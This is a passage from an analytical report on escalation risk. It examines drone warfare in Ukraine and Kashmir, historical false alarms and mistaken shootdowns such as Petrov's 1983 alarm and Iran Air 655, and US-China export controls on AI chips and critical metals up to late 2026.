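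On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack strategic bombers at several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Its security service had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them on trucks, whose drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. The drones took off from the trucks near the bases. Russia uses the bombers to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine but also keeps them for nuclear war. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the number was about 20, with around ten destroyed.

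Russia's published nuclear policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Keith Kellogg, then an American envoy, warned that striking part of a country's nuclear forces raised the risk because nobody could know how the other side would react. Russia's main visible response to the strike on its bombers was an attack on 6 June with more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles. That attack was hard to distinguish from Russia's regular ones, since it had launched 472 drones the night before the bombers were hit.

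Ukraine's drone raid on Russian nuclear forces did not lead to nuclear escalation, which is evidence against the view that any such attack will. It is weaker evidence about second-strike capability, because Russia's ability to retaliate rests mainly on its submarines and land-based missiles, which the drones did not hit. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear that the raid was the start of a nuclear first strike. They might have interpreted the same raid very differently if the United States had carried it out.

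Russia's nuclear threats were tied more closely to how its army was doing and to the arrival of Western weapons than to any new technology. Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert in the first days of the invasion. American officials worried most about nuclear use in the autumn of 2022, when Russian troops were retreating and small drones did not yet dominate the front. In November 2024, just after the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia, Russia broadened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. It then fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Dnipro.

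Technology did contribute indirectly, because Western satellites, communications and guided rockets helped cause the retreats that frightened Moscow. But any effective weapon, including old-fashioned artillery, would have contributed in the same way. Russia's threats may have had some success, since the United States held back its longer-range missiles for many months, partly because it feared Russia's reaction.

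Drones have also crossed into NATO territory. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland asked its allies for consultations and did not treat the incursion as the start of a war. Poland would surely have found it harder to respond with the same restraint to a raid by twenty crewed bombers.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so their four days of fighting in May 2025 are a closer parallel to rivalry between major powers. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said belonged to militant groups, and Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets. India later admitted losing aircraft but did not say how many.

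Drones appeared in large numbers only after that. On 8 May India used drones that dive into their targets against Pakistani air defences, including a radar at Lahore. India said Pakistan then sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down 77 Indian drones by the next day. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate these numbers, but nobody disputes that this was the first large exchange of drones between nuclear-armed states.

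By 10 May the two sides were firing missiles at each other's air bases. India hit Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but its defence minister then denied that it had taken place. A ceasefire began that evening.

Drones arguably slowed the escalation. They let each government answer the other without risking pilots, and the loss of dozens of them provoked no special anger, which is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's wargames. Without drones, the two sides might have moved straight from the first air strikes to missiles.

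The sequence also fits a more pessimistic reading. The drones spread the fighting to many more places than the air strikes had, and the attacks on radars weakened the defences against later attacks. A commander who loses radars has to wonder whether a larger attack is about to follow, and in this case one did within two days.

In February 2019, after a bombing in Kashmir, India and Pakistan each carried out air strikes. Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and the crisis eased when it released him two days later. The fighting in 2025 was heavier and reached further, but drones are only one of several possible reasons. India had also acquired better missiles and aircraft since 2019, and its government had promised a harsher response to attacks. It seems clear that drones neither started the 2025 crisis nor kept it small. The killings in Kashmir started it, and missiles were the most threatening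 weapons by the end.

### How a war between major powers would differ

No two major powers fought each other directly in any of these wars, and a war between major powers would differ in more than size. The United States could press both India and Pakistan to stop, and it claimed credit for the ceasefire, though India denied that anyone had mediated. In a war between the United States and China, no stronger outsider could put that pressure on both sides.

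The opponents also left most of each other's space systems and nuclear command networks alone. Ukraine's raids on radars and bombers were exceptions, and Iran had no nuclear forces to defend. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would have strong military reasons to attack satellites and communications in the first hours. Many theories about AI and escalation concern that situation, and no recent war has tested them.

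The absence of nuclear use in so few crises is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose every crisis as serious as those in Ukraine or Kashmir carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, a risk most people would consider appalling. There would still be a 73 per cent chance of getting through three of them without a nuclear explosion.

The record of wars also excludes those that never began. If cheap drones have persuaded some government that an invasion would fail, there is no battle to show it. If confidence in AI targeting made leaders in Washington or Jerusalem more willing to attack Iran, the evidence would be in the advice they received before 28 February, which neither government has released.

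## Case reports: false alarms, mistaken shootdowns and lost drones

Some accidents that might have started a war are documented in detail, including in official inquiries. These records show how people and machines fail together under real pressure, which is hard to reproduce in an experiment.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and a few minutes later that it had launched several. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the crew of the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite pictures did not show a launch. Petrov reported to the command centre above his that the alarm was false.

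Stanislav Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and he knew that the satellite system, in service for less than a year, was unreliable. The number of missiles also seemed wrong. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he later told the *Washington Post*, in an interview held by the National Security Archive. Investigators found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Outside analysts writing for armscontrol.ru suspect that reflected sunlight was the cause.

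Podvig doubts the popular claims that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors and that this prevented a nuclear war. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), at least three higher command centres would have assessed it before anyone acted.

The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch on warning. Its leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which allowed missile units to receive a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's account of these procedures makes it seem unlikely that war would have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, though Horowitz takes the more common view that it easily could have.

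Other false alarms support Podvig. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a training program for a visiting official without telling his superiors. It simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody had begun the procedure for retaliation.

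The United States did not know about the 1983 alarm, so it did nothing that could have made the supposed attack look real. A preliminary command might have led it to react if American intelligence had noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire.

The same alarm could be more dangerous now. Since 2020 Russia's published nuclear policy has listed reliable data on a missile launch as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Russia added a mass launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have chosen this wording mainly to keep an attacker guessing. But if Russia did launch on warning, its officers would have only minutes to find a mistake.

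President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, once heard that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. The Arms Control Association reports that he was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false. Software for simulating an attack had somehow got into the live warning system.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's memories with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system.

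The airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis tracked it correctly as it climbed along a civilian air route and sent a civilian transponder code. But another display on the ship briefly showed a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and its operator announced that the approaching plane was an F-14. He had left the equipment set to the area around the airport, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

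As the aircraft came closer, a second crew member repeatedly called out that it was descending, although his screen showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking his own screen. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about 10 away. The airliner's pilot had not answered the ship's radio warnings, probably because he was not listening to the emergency frequency.

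Navy medical staff suggested that the crew member who reported the descent had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure what is happening misperceives evidence that doesn't fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence reports had warned of one that weekend. Their rules of engagement also encouraged them to act early. After an Iraqi missile killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* in 1987, the navy had stressed to its commanders that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

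According to the inquiry, Aegis had the plane's correct height, course and transponder code, but it could not identify types of aircraft and so never identified the plane as an airliner. The inquiry therefore supports only part of the account by Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. A civilian code was not proof of a civilian plane, since a military aircraft could also send one. The investigating admiral thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

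His superiors disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't, because an unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship would still have looked threatening. Both men were judging their own military's conduct. Crowe argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility, and he did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

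Iran accused the United States of deliberately shooting down the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The first American account probably made matters worse. Crowe had said that the plane was diving and outside its normal route, but the inquiry contradicted him on both points, as the newspaper's *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports.

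Iran did not respond with a major attack. It was exhausted after almost eight years of war with Iraq and accepted a ceasefire later that month. Some historians think the shootdown hastened that decision by convincing Iranian leaders that the United States was entering the war against them. If so, the misunderstanding helped end the war, but a stronger country with the same belief might well have retaliated.

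### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In both cases the Patriot crews mistook the aircraft for an enemy missile.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains the first mistake. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Its criteria were meant to be broad enough to cover such missiles from anywhere in the world, and the jet met them as it descended towards its base. The Tornado's identification system had failed, probably without alerting the crew, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.

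The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed but listed those rules among the causes, because they did too little to protect friendly aircraft.

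The F/A-18 was shot down even though more people were checking. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for a missile, and how each report made the others more confident. But agreement is strong evidence only when the observers are likely to make different mistakes. If two systems each misjudge one aircraft in 20,000, both will misjudge the same one about once in 400 million if their errors are unrelated, but once in 20,000 if they share the same flaw. RAND explains that this is why nuclear warning systems look for a launch on both satellites and radar.

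American Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, so friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of their engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights, which puts the rate of mistaken shootdowns at about one per 20,000 flights. The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

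Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, mostly blames decisions made years before the shootdowns. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught crews to watch for it. Hawley sees automation bias in the shootdowns, but attributes it to how the army trained its operators.

Britain and the United States were allies and shared their evidence, so neither mistake risked a war between them. The same error near Taiwan could destroy a Chinese aircraft, and China would have little reason to accept an American explanation.

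### Whether to believe the machine

Telling crews to trust their machines more would have helped on the *Vincennes*, but it would have been bad advice for Petrov and the Patriot crews. Petrov had a second source of information, the satellite pictures, and he used it. The officer advising the captain of the *Vincennes* also had a second source in front of him but didn't look at it. The battery that shot down the Tornado had very little other information to check, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

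Expectations also affected these decisions. Petrov thought an attack was improbable, even though relations were tense and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, while the crew of the *Vincennes* expected to be attacked. Officers in a crisis between the United States and China would be more likely to expect an attack, as the *Vincennes* crew did, so a false alarm would be most dangerous when an attack seemed plausible.

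Better technology might not remove the danger. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because the system had a poor record, and officers may be more willing to believe a system with a good one. Suppose a crude system produces ten false alarms a year and officers believe 1 per cent of them. They would be fooled about once in ten years. If a better system produced only one false alarm a year but officers believed it 20 per cent of the time, they would be fooled about once in five years.

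### Drones between rivals

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said its tracking data showed the drone in international airspace, and Iran said its own data showed it in Iranian airspace.

President Trump prepared strikes on three Iranian sites, then called them off. He said he stopped them ten minutes before launch, after hearing that about 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Fortune (2019) adds that he had long opposed being drawn into a war in the Middle East. A senior official said that planes were already in the air, according to the US Institute of Peace (USIP). Trump denied this and said he had not given final approval, in an interview described in DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019).

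Trump's reasoning closely matches that of the players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, who recommended strikes only after losing a crew. His later decisions also fit this pattern. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia, bombed its bases two days later, and within a week had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Other events that week also influenced the decision to kill Soleimani, so the contractor's death can't fully explain it.

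The 2019 case also supports a gloomier view of drones. Iran reportedly said it had chosen not to shoot down a nearby US Navy plane with 35 people on board (WOAI, 2019). If that is true, Iran fired on the drone because it had no crew, yet its loss still brought the United States close to a strike that might have killed 150 people.

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and one of them hit its propeller, so the drone's operators brought it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and blamed the drone's own manoeuvres, but on 16 March the United States published video from the drone's camera showing the approach and the damage. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by phone, and the United States continued its flights and did not retaliate.

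A crew can make such a dispute harder to settle. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, in the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing in China, which detained its 24 crew members for 11 days while the governments argued over an apology. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the same sea in 2016, China returned it within a week.

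It is less clear that drones make incidents more frequent. In July 2023 Russian fighters harassed American drones over Syria several times and damaged at least one with a flare. This looks like a habit, and the mild response in March may have encouraged it, but Russian pilots also flew dangerously close to crewed aircraft.

Two incidents in September 2025 allow a rough comparison of how NATO responded to drones and to crewed aircraft. Allied aircraft shot down some of the Russian drones over Poland. Nine days later, according to Estonia, three crewed Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in its airspace, and NATO jets intercepted them without firing. Both Poland and Estonia asked their allies for consultations. The allies were readier to fire on drones than on crewed aircraft, although the drones may also have seemed more likely to hit something on the ground.

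Drones therefore seem to make it easier both to attack and to forgive an attack. The evidence for easier forgiveness is stronger, because it comes from wargames as well as real decisions. Nobody has published a count of crewed and uncrewed encounters that would show whether incidents have risen enough to cancel the benefit. Forgiveness may also depend on what the drone was doing. A government might tolerate losing a camera drone over the sea, but not one that was guarding its missile submarines.

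### Survivorship bias

Every known nuclear false alarm ended without a nuclear war, but survivorship bias makes this poor evidence that the safeguards work. If one of these alarms had led to war, people would remember it as the start of that war, so a list of near misses leaves out the failures by definition.

Such a list shows little about how likely a false alarm is to cause a war. If the Cold War were repeated 100 times, with five serious false alarms each time and a 10 per cent chance that each alarm would cause a war, about 59 of the repetitions would avoid one. Historians in those 59 would find five false alarms, no war and several officers who had helped prevent one. If the chance were only 0.1 per cent, more than 99 repetitions would avoid war, and their historians would find the same record. Avoiding war through all five alarms is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely at the lower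 risk as at the higher one, even though the risk per alarm differs a hundredfold.

The stories can also exaggerate the danger, because people prefer to retell the ones in which a single person saves the world. Secrecy makes the danger look smaller. Podvig finds almost no documentary evidence on Soviet accidents and relies mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

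The number of safeguards left when a false alarm ended is a more useful measure of danger than whether it ended well. In 1983, several layers of command and a policy of waiting for explosions still stood between the computer and a launch. In the American alarm, Brzezinski was about to advise the president to retaliate. Both ended peacefully, but the American alarm seems to have come much closer to disaster.

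Air defense records include failures as well as successes, so investigators can estimate how often mistaken shootdowns happen. For the Patriot, they can divide two errors by 41,000 flights, though the resulting rate is uncertain. No one can calculate such a rate for nuclear war, and the designers of an AI warning system would not be able to either.

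## The trade record: export controls and retaliation

Trade restrictions are much easier to study than near misses because governments have to publish them. The published restrictions and their dates show what the United States and China did and how quickly each responded to the other, but they are weaker evidence of why each country acted.

### Chips and metals, 2022–2024

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Part of the rule took effect the same day, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most American export controls, said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

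The main targets were the processors that train AI models in data centres. Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, designed weaker versions that stayed within the limits for sale in China. A year later the United States restricted those too.

China first replied with a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO). It began to restrict metal exports only in July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its own limits on chipmaking machines. China's later replies usually came within days.

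| American or allied step | Chinese reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | 12 December: complaint to the WTO | 66 days |
| 30 June 2023: Dutch licences for chipmaking machines | 3 July: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 days |
| 17 October 2023: tighter American chip limits | 20 October: licences for graphite | 3 days |
| 2 December 2024: limits on memory chips and more equipment | 3 December: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 1 day |
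| 2 April 2025: American tariffs on most of the world | 4 April: licences for seven rare earths, alongside tariffs | 2 days |
| 29 September 2025: controls extended to subsidiaries of listed firms | 9 October: much wider rare-earth controls | 10 days |
| 31 May 2026: guidance on chips for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | 4 June: verbal protest | 4 days |
| 16 November 2026: limits on remote access to chips | 17 November: protest and threat; 24 November: pause on metal controls extended | 1 and 8 days |

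The metals have military uses of their own. Manufacturers use gallium in radar, germanium in night-vision equipment and antimony in ammunition.

The exchange of December 2024 was the clearest case of retaliation. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports 140 additions to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors depend on. The Bureau of Industry and Security said one aim was to impair the ability of certain countries and organisations to produce advanced chips. China imposed its ban the next day.

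Officials can't write an export control in a day, so China must have had the measure ready. It may have wanted some of these controls anyway. The short gaps are therefore good evidence that American actions determined when China acted, but weaker evidence that China would not otherwise have restricted the metals.

### Tariffs and the 2025 truce

The worst clash so far began over tariffs. In April 2025 China responded to President Trump's new tariffs partly by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By May, China's exports of rare-earth magnets had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier, and Ford had stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of the magnets.

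The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the restriction as part of a deal to restore rare-earth supplies. In April it had also blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to the deal over rare-earth magnets.

In September the United States extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. China replied with rare-earth controls that covered some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. The Chinese rules also required case-by-case review of exports for developing AI with potential military uses, so Chinese trade rules now link AI to weapons, as American ones do.

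Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China suspended the October controls and most of its ban of December 2024. But Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban's clause forbidding dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force. China was willing to bargain only over sales to civilian firms.

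The United States relaxed its chip controls further in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to an official opinion of January 2009 that the export rules did not cover computing power supplied over the cloud. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese firms access to American chips.

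The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November and has two main requirements:

1. **Chips for five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
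2. **Chips for remote computing.** Anywhere in the world, exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.

A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. A data centre that already had them must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which the Bureau does not consider the same kind of threat.

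Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, which would have been well over the limit. The rule counts linked sites together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

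The Bureau justifies the rule mainly on military grounds. It argues that computing on this scale can train and run models that help with "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons", as well as cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order. The Bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions, so an export control could lead to limits on unrelated trade.

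Domestic politics probably decided the timing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on 12 November that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's former chief executive. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the Commerce Department, with writing the rule.

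The military argument could still be true. As with China's controls on metals, officials were already preparing a measure, and an event gave them a reason to release it.

### Why China held back

The rule came out as Trump was leaving for a summit with Xi in Shenzhen. The next day China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

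China could have carried out that threat simply by letting its pause on the metals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the pause to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets.

The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several possible reasons for Xi's patience. He wants calm relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and he is due to meet Trump again in December. Trump had persuaded Nvidia to bring back Huang, who favours selling chips to China. Beijing also did not yet know how strictly the United States would enforce the rule.

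Beijing may also have disliked the rule less than it claimed. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, partly to help domestic producers such as Huawei. Making American chips harder to rent would also help those producers.

This episode is good evidence against an automatic spiral, in which every restriction provokes another. It was also the third time in six months that China had responded to an American technology restriction only by protesting. In May the United States confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms also needed licences for advanced chips (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), and China protested (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and the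 commerce ministry protested again (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

One explanation is that each government learned in 2025 how much the other could hurt it, so both now avoid the most damaging steps. This would be a kind of economic deterrence. The explanation fits China's behaviour better than America's, since the United States issued the November rule even though China could cut off metal exports again.

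The restraint could also be short-lived. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch". The new pause ends three weeks before existing data centres must have their licences, so Beijing can see how the first applications go before it decides. A separate pause on wider rare-earth controls expires on 10 January, and an American investigation that could add tariffs on Chinese goods is due to finish by the end of the year.

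### How much of world trade is affected

The number of new trade restrictions has risen sharply, but military AI can explain only a small part of the rise. Global Trade Alert, a project that tracks trade policy, recorded about 3,000 new restrictions in each of 2022 and 2023, around three times as many as in 2019. A simple count gives a ban on AI chips the same weight as a minor quota on farm goods, so it is a better measure of how often governments act than of how much trade they block.

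Export restrictions on critical materials increased more than fivefold between 2009 and 2020, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) inventory of export restrictions on industrial raw materials. All of that growth came before the chip controls, and much of it came from countries such as India, Argentina and Vietnam, which often restrict exports to raise revenue or keep processing at home.

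Tariffs affect far more trade by value than export controls do. The WTO estimated that new tariffs and similar measures in the year to mid-October 2025 affected about $2.6 trillion of imports, more than four times the previous year's figure. Nvidia's sales to China in its 2025 financial year were about $17 billion, less than 1 per cent of the WTO's total. These figures understate the importance of chips, because they leave out trade that controls have already stopped and because other industries depend on chips. But worry about a rival's AI gives a government little reason to put tariffs on unrelated goods such as furniture.

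Stated motives show a similar pattern. In *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (2024), Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues classified more than 2,500 government measures from 2023 by the reasons governments gave. Competitiveness in strategic industries was the most common reason, ahead of climate change, secure supply chains and national security. They also found some support for a subsidy spiral. When China, the European Union or the United States subsidised a product, there was a 74 per cent chance that one of the others would subsidise it within a year. Imitation may explain some of this, but all three also have their own reasons to make batteries and chips.

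### What the controls did

China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. After it began to require export licences for antimony in September 2024, its exports of antimony products fell by 97 per cent in a month. By late November the European price had reached $39,000 a tonne, more than three times the January price. The licensing requirement doesn't explain the whole increase, because supplies were already tight and prices were rising before China announced the controls.

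The total ban on sales to the United States changed less than it seemed to. Chinese customs had recorded no direct shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, before the ban. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, nearly as much as in the previous three years together, and some of it probably came from China despite the ban.

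The US Geological Survey used a model of the American economy to estimate that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium for a year would cost $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of output, and more than double the price of gallium. The markets for these metals are tiny, so China's leverage comes from the few buyers, including weapons makers, that can't easily do without the metals. Rare-earth magnets give China more leverage because far more factories need them.

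Chip controls have cost American suppliers more. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues tracked the share prices of American companies after export controls were announced on their Chinese customers. The shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what market movements would predict, wiping out some $130 billion in total value. The suppliers' profits and employment also fell, and they cut ties with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with American or allied ones.

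That study covers many industries, and share prices measure what investors expected to lose. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the United States blocked its H20 chip in April 2025, but its worldwide sales were growing fast enough to absorb the loss easily.

The controls' effect on China's progress is harder to judge. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip more advanced than many American officials had thought possible under the controls. But China may struggle to make such chips in large numbers. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though he had an interest in presenting the controls as a success. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000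 to several hundred thousand.

Renting data centres abroad seems to matter more to China's computing supply than smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. If the United States closed both routes and China found no replacement, China would have about 60 per cent of the forecast total, or about 80 per cent if enforcement stopped only half of this supply.

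None of these figures measures the effect on China's armed forces. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, but a military headquarters could run a finished model on far fewer. A country's armed forces also get priority for its chips. The controls could therefore slow Chinese AI companies considerably but military AI much less, at least until the armed forces need models that China's companies can't train.

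### Countries caught in between

A dispute between two powers can also affect a third country, as it has in Malaysia. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) puts data-centre and cloud investment at 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026. Projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk.

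The smuggling investigation and the fear of new controls frightened lenders before the rule existed. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, quotes bankers on 13 November as saying that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled.

Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply with the American rule, and his ministry prepared to notify 117 approved projects while it asked Washington for clarification, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He may not be able to exempt those investors,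 because the chips come from American companies and the United States can withhold them from any data centre. The United States is therefore applying weaponised interdependence to a country that is not its rival.

The Netherlands and Japan had more influence, because China could not make the most advanced chips without their machines. Both agreed in early 2023 to restrict exports, but a control announced long before it takes full effect can help a rival stock up. The Dutch company ASML at first sold more to China, because customers there hurried to buy the older machines that were still legal. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2024.

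China has since retaliated against the Netherlands in a dispute over chips that have little to do with AI. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and several carmakers had to cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

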